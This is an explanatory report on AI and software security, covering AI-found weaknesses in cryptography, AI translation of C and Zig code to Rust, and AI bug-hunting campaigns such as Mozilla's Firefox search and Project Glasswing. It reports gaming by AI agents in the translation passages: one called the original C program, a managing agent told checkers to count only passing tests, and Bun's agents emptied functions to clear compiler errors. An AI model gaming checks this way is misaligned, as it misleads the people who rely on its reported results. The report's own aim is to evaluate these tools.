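An advantage of 0 means doing no better than a coin toss, and 1 means always being right. In the DDH problem, the solver sees a public number g and the values g^a and g^b, computed in a special kind of arithmetic from secret powers a and b, and has to tell g^(ab) from a random value. If nobody can do that noticeably better than guessing, the right-hand side is tiny, and so is the eavesdropper's advantage in telling the key from random data.

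If somebody finds a fast way to solve the problem, the right-hand side becomes 1, and the theorem guarantees only that the eavesdropper's advantage is at most 1, which is always true. Cryptographers trust such problems because decades of attempts to solve them have failed, and AI can now make new attempts very quickly.

A broken assumption does more damage than a bug, which affects one program until its users install a fix. If someone solved a problem that cryptography assumes is hard, every program relying on that assumption would be affected, verified or not, and a fix could not protect messages that an attacker had already recorded.

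Buterin warned about this in a post on 8 October 2026. As Ishtiaque reports it, he argued that AI-assisted mathematical research could uncover unknown weaknesses in lattice-based cryptography, his particular concern. Lattices are regular grids of points in many dimensions, and ML-DSA and methods for computing on encrypted data are secure only if certain lattice problems are hard to solve. Buterin asked developers to prepare for weaknesses in both conventional and quantum-resistant methods, but told cryptocurrency holders not to rush their funds into new wallets. He did not claim that anyone had broken a deployed cipher.

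### What AI has found in ciphers so far

The AI results published by then were modest. OECD's *AI System 'Mythos' Uncovers Vulnerabilities in Encryption Standards, Raising Security Concerns* (2026) reports that in July, Claude Mythos found attacks on weakened or experimental ciphers. None worked against AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, in the form people use.

The four papers Anthropic released on 30 November bear directly on Buterin's concern. One gives a new quantum attack on structured lattices, the type that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. A newly formed panel of cryptographers assessed it in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026). The attack would need far more than 2^1000 operations against even the smallest versions of the two standards, so it is much less efficient than previously known attacks.

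Structured lattices consist of k blocks of size n, and making the blocks larger would raise security against the new attack much more slowly than designers had expected. But ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep n at 256 and add blocks to increase security. The panel expects people to improve the attack and doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. Anthropic found no better attack by ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and some of its results strengthen the case for unstructured lattices, which are slower to use. The panel also mentions slightly faster attacks by ordinary computers on structured lattices. These attacks build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about which problems computers cannot solve quickly.

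The December news was worse for systems already in use. On 2 December three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat and that the National Security Agency's guidance did not describe any algorithm as broken. Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice papers and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, which include ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

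The companies did not name the systems. *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (Ma, 2026) reports that they are also withholding their methods. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves could be at risk. Signal's X3DH uses elliptic curves, so the DDH theorem would give a weaker security guarantee, or none, if Prince's advice turns out to be right.

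AI has found real weaknesses in deployed cryptography, but nobody has publicly shown an attack that reads protected messages. Anthropic and OpenAI are acting as though one may come. They plan to move their systems to post-quantum methods by mid-2027 instead of several years later, while an executive order from June 2026 gives US agencies until 2035 to finish.

Switching to the new standards also carries a risk, because they rely on structured lattices, and Anthropic says its results "lower our long-term confidence" in those. The review panel still recommends switching, at the highest security level each system can support, and combining methods based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. Cloudflare already protects about 70 percent of its browser traffic with ML-KEM, usually paired with an older method. If the older method is one of those with a weakness, the pair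 may be only as strong as ML-KEM.

The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quotes, said in July that this is the best time for a powerful new way of attacking cryptographic standards to appear, because the world is choosing new ones anyway, and that the problems that survive will deserve more trust. That trust depends on other people knowing what the AI companies tried. The review panel has asked the companies to publish which systems resisted attack and how much effort they spent on each.

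## Field data on memory-safe languages and AI translation of old code

Few programs come with a machine-checked proof, but programmers have already written many millions of lines in memory-safe languages. These languages rule out much less than a full proof does, but they do rule out a major source of vulnerabilities. According to *Solving the memory safety problem, once and for all* (Wallach, 2026), a talk by a DARPA programme manager, roughly 70 percent of reported vulnerabilities in critical systems such as Windows and Chrome exploit memory errors in C or C++.

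### What Rust's compiler rejects

In C, a function receives the 64-byte buffer from the earlier example as an address without a length, so the faulty program keeps writing past the buffer's end when a 100-byte message arrives. Rust keeps the length with the address. Its compiler rejects code that writes through a bare address unless the programmer has marked that code "unsafe", so a literal copy of the faulty C program doesn't compile as ordinary Rust.

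A programmer could still forget the limit and write a Rust loop that copies the whole message. The message's length isn't known at compile time, so the compiler accepts the loop and adds a check that stops the copy at the 65th byte.

Rust's ownership rules catch a related mistake, called a use-after-free, before the program runs. For example, the program might release the buffer's memory after handling a message, while a logging routine keeps the address and reads from it later. By then the memory may hold something else, perhaps data an attacker put there. In Rust, every piece of memory has one owner, and the program releases the memory when its owner goes out of scope. Other code may borrow the memory, either many readers at a time or a single writer. The compiler rejects any program in which a borrow could outlast the owner, so it would reject the logging routine.

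Translating code into a memory-safe language doesn't prevent errors of logic. Wallach shows a C program that copies a password into an 8-byte buffer next to a flag recording whether the password was right. A long input overwrites the flag, and the program lets an attacker in. Google's Gemini translated it into Rust that accepts input of any length, which removes the overflow. But the Rust version still compares the input with a password written into the program, and anyone who can read the program file can learn it.

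Safe Rust programs can also crash. Wallach traces a Cloudflare outage in November 2025 to Rust code that assumed a value was present and stopped the program when it was missing. And programmers can't avoid unsafe code altogether, because they need it to control hardware and call C libraries. In unsafe code, they have to guarantee some of what the compiler normally checks themselves.

### Android's record since 2019

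Google's Android team began moving new development to memory-safe languages around 2019, mainly Java, Kotlin and later Rust. These are the figures Google has published for memory-safety vulnerabilities:

| Year | Memory-safety vulnerabilities | Share of all Android vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 223 | 76% |
| 2022 | 85 | 36% |
| 2024 | 36 (projected from 27 by September) | 24% |
| 2025 | – | below 20% |

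The 2019 and 2022 counts come from Google (2022), the 2024 figures from Google (2024), and the latest share from *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). The count rose slightly in 2023, a year with unusually many reports, although the share kept falling.

The counts of memory-safety vulnerabilities are better evidence than their share of the total, because the share also falls when other kinds increase. Together, the counts and shares imply that Android had about 70 vulnerabilities of other kinds in 2019 and about 150 in 2022. If the other kinds had stayed at 70, the memory-safety share in 2022 would have been 55 percent instead of 36. Android's total stayed at around 20 a month over those years, so the total alone doesn't show the drop in memory-safety vulnerabilities.

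The remaining vulnerabilities were less severe, however. In 2022, memory errors made up 36 percent of Android's vulnerabilities but 86 percent of the critical ones and 89 percent of those an attacker could exploit remotely. A flaw in a permission check usually exposes one kind of data, while a memory error can give an attacker access to everything the program can reach.

Android had about 5 million lines of Rust by November 2025. Its developers had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in that code, a buffer overflow in an image library called CrabbyAVIF, and fixed it before any public release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ code. A rate based on one case is uncertain, but even if developers had missed five more, Rust's rate would still be about 800 times lower.

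A better objection is that Rust code is young, so people have had less time to find its flaws. But Android already had 1.5 million lines of Rust at the end of 2022, and Google's simulations assume that a vulnerability survives for 2.5 years on average. If those lines had contained flaws at the C and C++ rate, people would have found roughly 1,000 of them by late 2025.

About 4 percent of Android's Rust, or 200,000 lines, is unsafe code. If those lines were as risky as C, they would contain about 200 memory-safety vulnerabilities. They seem to contain far fewer, and Vander Stoep offers possible reasons: most of Rust's checks still apply inside unsafe blocks, developers keep the blocks small, and reviewers look harder at them. The CrabbyAVIF overflow would have been hard to exploit on most phones, because Android's memory allocator puts guard pages around large blocks of memory, and a write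 into a guard page crashes the program.

### What the comparison can establish

Google did not assign languages to engineers at random. A team is more likely to choose Rust for a new, self-contained component than for a tangled old one, where changes are more likely to go wrong in any language. So some of Rust's advantage may come from the projects and people that use it.

Selection bias is a serious concern for Google's productivity figures, since Rust may have gone to more enthusiastic developers or easier projects. Medium and large Rust changes are rolled back, or withdrawn after a problem is found, about a quarter as often as C++ changes. Rust changes also need about 20 percent fewer revisions and spend 25 percent less time in review. Google compared only changes of similar size by its own Android developers, many of whom write both languages, which removes some of the bias. Rust's rollback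 rate also kept falling as more developers adopted the language, whereas an advantage that came only from early enthusiasts should have shrunk. But easier projects could still explain a good part of the fourfold difference. Comparing the same engineers' work in both languages, on components of the same age, would be more convincing.

The gap in memory errors, though, is at least a factor of hundreds, which is too large for easier projects to plausibly explain, and its cause is known. It is less clear whether Rust also explains the whole fall from 223 vulnerabilities to 36. Over the same period Google added fuzzing and a hardened memory allocator, and it acknowledged that correlation isn't necessarily causation. But it said other projects had adopted the same tools without seeing a similar shift. Google is reporting on its own strategy, but it publishes the vulnerabilities in Android's security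 bulletins, where others can count them.

### The half-life of a vulnerability

In 2024 most of Android's code was still in memory-unsafe languages, and the amount of unsafe code had kept growing, yet memory-safety vulnerabilities had fallen by more than 80 percent. Google argues that this is because people find and fix flaws over time, so older code contains fewer of them than new code. It cites a 2022 study of open-source projects, which found that most vulnerabilities are in new or recently changed code.

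If the decay is exponential, half of the remaining flaws disappear every h years, where h is the half-life, so the share left after t years is 2^(−t/h). The average lifetime of 2.5 years in Google's simulation corresponds to a half-life of about 1.7 years. At that rate, new code has about 7.4 times as many vulnerabilities per line as five-year-old code. The lifetimes in the 2022 study give a factor of 3.4.

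This has an odd consequence for anyone deciding what to rewrite. Take a program with 1,000 memory-safety flaws and a half-life of two years, whose developers add just enough new flaws each year to keep the total constant. They can either rewrite half of the old code in Rust at once and go on writing new code in C, or leave the old code alone and write all new code in Rust:

| Years from now | Rewrite half the old code | Write only new code safely |
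|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 750 | 500 |
| 4 | 875 | 250 |
| 6 | 938 | 125 |

The rewrite looks much better on the first day, but new flaws soon offset the old ones it removed. In Google's more gradual simulation, the code doubles every six years and new code takes ten years to move to safe languages, yet vulnerabilities still fall sharply. Google concluded that companies need not throw away their existing C and C++ and should instead invest in making old and new code work together.

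### When AI can find the old flaws

Somebody has to find a flaw before it can be fixed, so measured lifetimes leave out any flaw that nobody has yet been able to recognize, however old it is.

Suppose the program in the example also has 300 flaws that only a much better bug finder can detect. After six years of safe new code, 125 of the ordinary flaws and all 300 of the hard ones remain, so an attacker with the better tool has 425 to look for. The OpenBSD bug that Claude Mythos understood is an example of the hard kind.

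The same tool can help defenders. If it cut the half-life of all the flaws from two years to six months, one sixteenth of them would remain after two years instead of half. But the patch gap would persist, and attackers would have the tool too.

Android's recent updates don't settle how much of this is happening. The November 2026 update fixed more than 200 vulnerabilities, including a critical one that lets an attacker run code on a phone without the user doing anything (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). That is about ten times the monthly average in Google's 2022 data, but the October update fixed only 25 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's October 2026 Updates Patch 25 Vulnerabilities*). Monthly counts this uneven may reflect when Google releases fixes as much as when people find flaws, and they don't show who or what found them.

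If AI makes hidden flaws in old code easy to find, the case for leaving that code alone becomes much weaker. Somebody would have to search it thoroughly or replace it. Replacement used to be too expensive for most owners. Wallach cites an industry estimate of $1 trillion for rewriting a billion lines, or $1,000 per line.

### How to turn C into Rust

A rule-based translator replaces each construct in a C program with an equivalent in Rust. The best-known one, c2rust, is fast and keeps the original behavior, including bugs. Wallach shows a three-line C program that greets the user by name, which becomes more than 30 lines of unsafe Rust and still crashes if the user gives no name. A C pointer doesn't record how much memory it points to or which part of the program must free it. A rule can't supply this missing information, so c2rust turns each pointer into a bare address and marks the code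 unsafe. Translated this way, the faulty copy would still write past the end of the 64-byte buffer.

A language model can work out the missing information from the rest of the program, as a person would. *IDEAS for TRACTOR* (Arvinte and Cornelius, 2026) describes Intel's *IDEAS* tool, which gives the model examples of how the C program uses each piece of data. In one case, a field was an untyped pointer, and only a function elsewhere in the code showed that it always pointed to a hash table. Given that function, the model chose the right Rust type in all ten attempts. The tool translates one function or data structure at a time, starting with those that the others depend on. A line at the top of every file makes the compiler reject unsafe code, and if a piece doesn't compile, the model tries again.

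Some tools have the model plan before it translates. In *SpeC2Rust*, Yao, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a model describe the purpose of each module in a C project, then generate Rust from those descriptions. They argue that the earlier approach of preserving the C program's layout carries its pointers and global variables over into Rust. All eight translated projects passed the original tests and contained no unsafe lines.

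The last step is to check that the two versions behave alike. Intel's tool wraps each translated piece so that C code can call it, puts it into the original program in place of the C version, and runs the tests on the hybrid. This catches an error before hundreds of other functions depend on it.

Yao and colleagues warn that a translation may pass every test without containing the original algorithm. Wallach thinks it is harder to produce evidence that a translation is equivalent to the original than to produce the translation. Old projects often lack good tests, and if the old code is the only statement of what the program should do, it's unclear which of its quirks the new version has to keep. A proof that the two versions agree on every input would be ideal, but it also requires deciding which behavior to specify.

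### TRACTOR and the test results

DARPA started its programme TRACTOR (Translating All C to Rust) in June 2025 with six teams. The programme aims to match the quality and style of a skilled Rust developer, according to DARPA's *TRACTOR* page. One team, from four universities, received $5 million, according to Barrett-Wilt (2025), in *Translating Legacy Code for a Safer Future*. Another, led by Galois, combines language models with conventional program analysis. Galois' *CRISP & CLEAR* explains that this is because models rewriting the output of the c2rust translator on their own run into compiler errors and size limits, and make things up.

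Intel is also on the programme, and has published results on its second set of test projects, 80 C programs of 150 to 3,000 lines that concentrate on risky uses of memory. Without feedback from tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 translated 63 well enough to pass every test, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 translated 73. With this feedback, they reached 70 and 75. However, some of the projects have only one test, and the programs are small. *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) found that most projects in existing benchmarks had fewer than 1,000 lines, and assembled eight with 11,400 to 83,700 lines to make testing more realistic.

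The most informative experiment kept some of the tests hidden. Wang, Paulsen and colleagues (2026), in *Mostly Automatic Translation of Language Interpreters from C to Safe Rust*, translated six interpreters, programs that run other programs and so often handle input from strangers. Their system, Reboot, strips an interpreter down to almost nothing, translates that, and then restores one feature after another, testing at each stage. They wrote a second set of tests that the system never saw:

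| Interpreter | Lines of C | Tests available to the system | Unseen tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| awk | 6,000 | 100% | 79% |
| picoc | 8,000 | 100% | 70% |
| gnu-bc | 8,000 | 100% | 79% |
| wren | 8,000 | 100% | 92% |
| mujs | 17,000 | 100% | 75% |
| pocketpy | 23,000 | 100% | 62% |

A translation could therefore pass every visible test and still fail more than a third of the others. The translations cost $460 to $1,780 each and took 28 to 90 hours, with a person stepping in at most 11 times for about five minutes. Five of the six were slower than the C versions, typically by 28 to 51 percent. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and newer models would probably do better.

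Wang and colleagues put 20 old vulnerabilities back into mujs, which runs JavaScript, and translated the result. Fourteen disappeared, and four turned from memory corruption into crashes or other lesser failures. The other two remained, and both let an attacker crash the program by making it call itself too many times. After translation, the worst an attacker could do with these vulnerabilities was stop the service, whereas before they could have taken over the machine.

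When the task was too hard, the AI agents cheated. In one attempt to translate pocketpy without stripping it down first, an agent called the original C program instead. In the next attempt, the agent managing the others told the checkers to look only at tests that already passed.

In its largest translation, Intel's tool turned about 112,000 lines from libgit2, a library for the version-control system Git, into safe Rust without tests to guide it. The cost averaged 55 cents for each of some 4,600 functions and other pieces, or roughly $2,500 in total and 2 cents per line. The result compiled, but `git blame`, the command that lists who last changed each line of a file, crashed immediately. The model had compared the addresses of two items instead of their contents, so the comparison was always false. It had also left several file operations as empty stubs. One engineer got the command working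 exactly as in C with eight hours of work and $6.50 of further AI use.

Memory safety did not prevent the mistake in that comparison, and such a mistake could do more harm than crashing a command. If a program used the same comparison to check whether a key was on a list of revoked keys, the answer would always be no, and the program would keep accepting stolen keys. *Code Quality Analysis of Translations from C to Rust* (2026) compared automatic translations of the GNU core utilities with a human one, and likewise found that newer methods remove some unsafe code but often add risks of crashes, slower running and problems between threads.

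AI can supply some of the missing tests. Intel had Claude Mythos write tests for 68 small C libraries. For the median library, they exercised 91 percent of the branches and cost $4.20. They guided the translation as well as expert-written tests did. But tests generated from the old program can only record what it does, which may include its mistakes.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, with over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, which, like C, leaves programmers to free memory themselves. Bun kept having use-after-free errors and memory leaks. In May 2026 Sumner used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to port 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. He described the work that July in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026). Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so the post also advertises the company's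 model.

Sumner didn't ask for idiomatic Rust. To keep the risk down, the port follows the Zig code closely:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude on a guide that matched Zig patterns to Rust ones, and had agents work out how long every stored piece of data should live.
2. After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents translated all 1,448. Two reviewing agents, which saw only the new code and had instructions to find fault with it, checked each change.
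3. The agents then worked through about 16,000 compiler errors. At first they got rid of some by emptying the functions that caused them, until Sumner changed the instructions.
4. Finally they fixed failing tests until the whole suite passed on six platforms.

The computing would have cost about $165,000 at public prices, or 31 cents per line. Sumner estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

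The team has fixed all 19 known regressions that the port introduced. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. For example, code inside Zig's `assert` runs in every build, while code inside Rust's `debug_assert!` doesn't run in release builds. One `debug_assert!` contained a step that updated the list of files to reload, so reloading broke for users but worked for developers testing a debug build.

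Another regression came from a placeholder value of 64 that the agents had left where the Zig code used 2,048. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects hit the limit, which triggered an old off-by-one bug copied from the Zig code. The Rust version stopped with an error, but Bun's earlier releases for macOS and Linux had no bounds checks, so the same bug would have written past the end of a list.

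About 4 percent of the new code is unsafe, and much of that consists of calls to C and C++ libraries. The compiler can't track how those libraries use memory. In one case caught in review, the Rust code passed a pipe to a C library to close, then freed the pipe's memory while the library still needed it. The compiler did not flag this use-after-free in the Rust code.

By July the team had counted 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. They range from crashes to miscolored help text, so not all of them are vulnerabilities. A test that built the same project 2,000 times in a row used 6.7 GB of memory before the port and 0.6 GB after. The port was also in use by then. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files in an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which runs on Bun.

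How much of the improvement comes from Rust is debatable. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Zig's creator Andrew Kelley (2026) attributes the trouble to how Sumner works, recalling that he rushed into problems before he was equipped to solve them and produced mediocre engineering. Sumner doesn't blame Zig either. He says other Zig projects don't have Bun's bugs because few of them mix manual memory management with JavaScript's automatic kind. The team also put the new code through 11 rounds of AI security review and began fuzzing its parsers around the clock, which would have improved the Zig version too.

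Sumner could trust the port largely because Bun's tests are written in TypeScript, so the same suite of more than a million checks could run against both the old program and the new one. The owner of an old C library can now get a Rust version just as cheaply, but with only a handful of tests to check it, has far less reason to install it.

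## Campaigns that use AI to find and fix bugs in open-source software

Most old C and C++ code will stay in use for years, since few owners have enough tests to trust a Rust replacement. Owners can still have a strong model search the old code for flaws, and then repair what it finds. Several companies did this in 2026 on software that billions of people use, and finding flaws was much easier than getting them fixed.

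### How Mozilla searched Firefox

Firefox was a hard target because Mozilla had fuzzed it for years, paid outsiders who reported flaws, and put each website in its own sandbox. Mozilla had also used earlier models, such as GPT-4, to look for flaws in risky code, but too many of their reports were wrong for the method to be practical on a large scale.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the change to more capable models and a better harness, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Mozilla built its harness on its fuzzing system. Each copy of the model worked on one file in a temporary virtual machine. Mozilla told the model that the code contained a bug and asked it to find the bug and build a test case. The model could run the test, so the harness could discard suspected bugs that nobody could reproduce. Other software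 removed duplicates, and engineers rated and fixed the rest.

One of the bugs concerned HTML tables. Firefox stores the number of rows a cell spans in 16 bits, so it reduces any number above 65,535 to that limit. But a value of 0 makes the cell stretch to the end of its part of the table, so a table with more than 65,535 rows could overflow the field. Fuzzers had missed this for years, presumably because random input almost never combines a value of 0 with such a long table.

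Mozilla also had the models look for ways out of the sandbox. It let them assume that an attacker already controlled the sandboxed process, and let them rewrite Firefox's code there freely. One bug they found was that RLBox, an extra sandbox around third-party libraries, did not check the values leaving it thoroughly enough. Buterin's insecure edge relies on sandboxes like these.

Firefox 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 flaws that Claude Mythos had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. Over the whole month it fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025:

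| Source of the bugs fixed in April 2026 | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Mythos, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in the same system | about 37 |
| Fuzzing and other internal methods | about 37 |
| Reports from outside Mozilla | 41 |

More than 100 people contributed code. Few open-source projects could find that many.

Mozilla gives a high rating to bugs that normal browsing can trigger and that show symptoms such as a use-after-free, even if they wouldn't let an attacker take over Firefox on their own. It generally doesn't build exploits to test them, preferring to spend the time on more fixes. An attacker would usually have to chain several bugs together, so nobody knows how many of the 271 would have been of practical use to one.

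### Whether Firefox will run out of flaws

Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*, published with Firefox 150, concluded that "the defects are finite" and that defenders can win decisively. Mozilla reasoned that Mythos could find every type of bug that the best human researchers can, so attackers would lose the advantage of spending months on a bug that no machine would detect, and that it had seen no bug that an elite researcher couldn't have found. It doesn't expect later models to uncover entirely new forms of flaw, because Firefox was designed in modules so that people could reason about it.

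To win decisively, Mozilla would have to find nearly all of Firefox's latent bugs faster than new ones appear. The campaign has so far produced little evidence on whether it can. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 fixes in Firefox 148, and a search with Mythos led to 271 in Firefox 150. Mozilla had improved its methods as well as its model, but the first count would still have underestimated the number of flaws by a factor of more than ten. Mozilla says it has not yet found all the latent bugs. Repeated searches that found fewer and fewer would be better evidence that it was close to doing so.

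Mozilla's second reason, if correct, would answer Sanfilippo's worry that each stronger model will expose a new layer of flaws. If code that people can understand contains only flaws that people can find, stronger models will eventually have no new flaws to expose. But Mozilla rates Mythos as about equal to the best human researchers, so it would not be expected to find bugs that they can't. Only a much stronger model can test the claim. Mozilla also warns that AI-written code might become too hard for people to understand, which would undermine the argument.

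OpenBSD is a reason for caution. The bug that Sanfilippo analyzed was 27 years old, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a much wider campaign. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) reports a 23-year-old use-after-free in OpenBSD's kernel. Both bugs were already in the code in 2006, when Ozment and Schechter's study found that reports of old flaws were becoming less frequent.

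Contestants at the Pwn2Own Berlin hacking contest win prizes for breaking into widely used software with flaws its makers don't know about. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found a flaw in Firefox during a safety evaluation, and Mozilla fixed it two days before the contest. According to OpenAI, this prompted five of the six Firefox entrants to withdraw, and nobody demonstrated a working attack on the browser. If they withdrew because they had all relied on that flaw, several skilled teams had found the same one independently. Rescorla's pessimistic conclusion in 2005 rested on the assumption that this seldom happens. This is only one case, and OpenAI has an interest in publicizing it, but it suggests that defenders can fix flaws that attackers have already found.

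Mozilla's most lasting gain may have come from a change it made before the campaign. Researchers had repeatedly escaped the sandbox by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which JavaScript objects inherit their behavior. Mozilla froze the prototypes by default instead of fixing each escape separately. The harness logs later showed that the models tried this route many times, and the frozen prototypes blocked them. In the breach model, the change lowered n, the number of flaws to search for.

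### The queue behind Project Glasswing

Anthropic launched Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and gave more than 40 other organizations access to its Mythos model. It offered up to $100 million in usage credits and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. Six weeks later, Anthropic reported in *Project Glasswing* (2026), its first progress report, that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical.

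Outsiders can't check most of these numbers, because the partners keep details private until users have had time to update. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it, that almost none of the flaws had been patched, and that Mythos is not better than other models at finding them. The last objection seems inconsistent with Mozilla's experience, although Mozilla changed its methods at the same time as its model.

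Anthropic's own scan of open-source projects is easier to examine because Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. Claude produces candidate flaws, and six outside security firms try to reproduce them, then report the real ones to the software's maintainers. By 2 November the firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidates and confirmed 94.2 percent of those they reviewed.

That percentage is less impressive than it looks because, as Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains, "confirmed" findings include duplicates and bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, such as those in code that attackers can't normally reach. Claude also tends to exaggerate severity. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 flaws that Mythos rated high or critical, and agreed with the rating for 62.4 percent of them.

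Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap later in the year. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude put 91.5 percent in the top two categories and the maintainers put 51.3 percent there. Garrity also says that of five reports about curl, a tool for transferring data, three were wrong, one described an ordinary bug, and one described a vulnerability.

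Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and some of the criticism goes too far. Anthropic's public ledger listed more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, which led Garrity to question what share of the reports were valid. But Anthropic also marks an entry as withdrawn when somebody edits its details, so a withdrawal may not be a false alarm. Garrity's complaint about the totals was better founded, because the dashboard showed 421 patched flaws when the ledger showed only 202.

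Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, recorded the figures from the dashboard's first day, so it is possible to see how the queue has grown:

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patches Anthropic knew of | 97 | 629 |
| Reports without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

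Reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches, and the queue tripled. At their average pace over those months, maintainers would need almost four years to clear it, even with no new reports. The true queue is shorter, since some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it and others will decide that a report doesn't need a fix. But the dashboard's count includes only reported flaws, and Anthropic holds many confirmed flaws that it hasn't had the capacity to report.

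Companies that fix their own code have moved much faster. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, a scanning tool for business customers, they used a publicly available model to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic says open-source fixes are slower because they usually need volunteers, some of whom had asked it to send reports more slowly.

### Whether AI can write the fixes

If AI could also write reliable patches, the queue would matter less. DARPA tested whether it could in its AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest for systems that find and repair flaws without human help. In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems worked for about 143 hours on real C and Java projects where the organizers had planted 63 flaws. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of them and patched 43, taking 45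 minutes per patch on average.

The systems also found real flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA first counted 18, with patches for 11. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that all 11 patched flaws were in Java and that the systems patched none of the six in C. The latest count, in *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), is 25 real flaws, 12 of them patched.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that a task could be a demonstration of a flaw, a patch, an assessment of another tool's warning, or a bundle linking these together, so the cost of about $152 per task that DARPA quotes is not the cost of repairing a flaw. The teams spent $359,000 in total and patched 43 planted flaws and 11 real ones, which is about $6,600 per patched flaw. This is still a poor estimate of what anyone else would spend, because seven systems searched the same code and much of their work overlapped.

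The planted flaws were not especially hard to find. In laboratory tests, Zhang and colleagues found 34 of the 63 with ordinary fuzzing. Six of the seven systems each found between 7 and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed, mostly with the help of language models, which could work out what input a complicated file format required. The final scores depended heavily on which systems kept running. Two of the stronger systems probably ran into trouble on a project whose compiled files took up about a terabyte.

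Zhang and colleagues then examined the quality of AI-written patches. They gave two general patching agents a demonstration of each flaw and asked for a fix. To pass the automatic checks, a patch had to compile, stop the crash and leave the project's tests passing. Two experts read every patch that passed and judged 20 of the 53 from Anthropic's Claude Code (38 percent) and 26 of the 57 from a simpler agent (46 percent) to be wrong. The two highest-scoring teams in the contest did better, with 16 and 21 percent of their patches wrong.

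Some faulty patches blocked one route to a flaw but left another open. Others hid the symptom, for example by limiting how many times an endless loop could run. A patch to an image library stopped a crash but produced the wrong colors at the edges of pictures, and another patch caused a memory leak by removing a line that freed memory.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws and a model finds 99. If every patch works, one flaw remains. If a fifth of the patches leave the flaw in place, about 21 remain, and the breach model predicts that an attacker who finds half of them will almost certainly get in. This estimate is too pessimistic, because some of the wrong patches removed the vulnerability but broke something else, and because the agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which is far behind the models of late 2026. Still, the tests caught none of these mistakes, and a project with weaker tests would miss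 even more.

Developers can catch more faulty patches by testing each patch against every known way to trigger the flaw and by fuzzing the repaired program. One contest team, Shellphish, fuzzed each patched program for five minutes. Experts found nothing wrong with the patches it submitted, though the team may also have been working on easier flaws.

Google and OpenAI have kept people in the process. Google has one agent, Big Sleep, that finds bugs and another, CodeMender, that fixes them. The latest published counts for both are from 2025. Techzine's *Google's AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* reports Big Sleep's count, and *Using advanced AI to fix critical software vulnerabilities* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reports that open-source projects accepted 72 of CodeMender's fixes in six months. CodeMender is also meant to rewrite code to remove a whole class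 of flaw.

In July 2026 Google connected CodeMender, its AI agent for fixing vulnerabilities, to OSS-Fuzz, its fuzzing service for open-source software. When the fuzzer finds a memory error in a C or C++ project, the agent looks for the cause and proposes a patch. Starting from a real crash nearly eliminates false reports. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) acknowledges that many AI-generated patches have "net-negative value" once the time maintainers spend reviewing them is counted. Google's engineers therefore review each patch during the trial period, and the service sends none to projects that restrict AI-written code.

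OpenAI's totals are much larger, but they mostly count suspected flaws, which is less informative than counting fixes. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that OpenAI's Codex Security tool had scanned 1.2 million commits (recorded code changes) in 30 days and flagged 792 critical problems, about one per 1,500 commits, and 10,561 high-severity ones.

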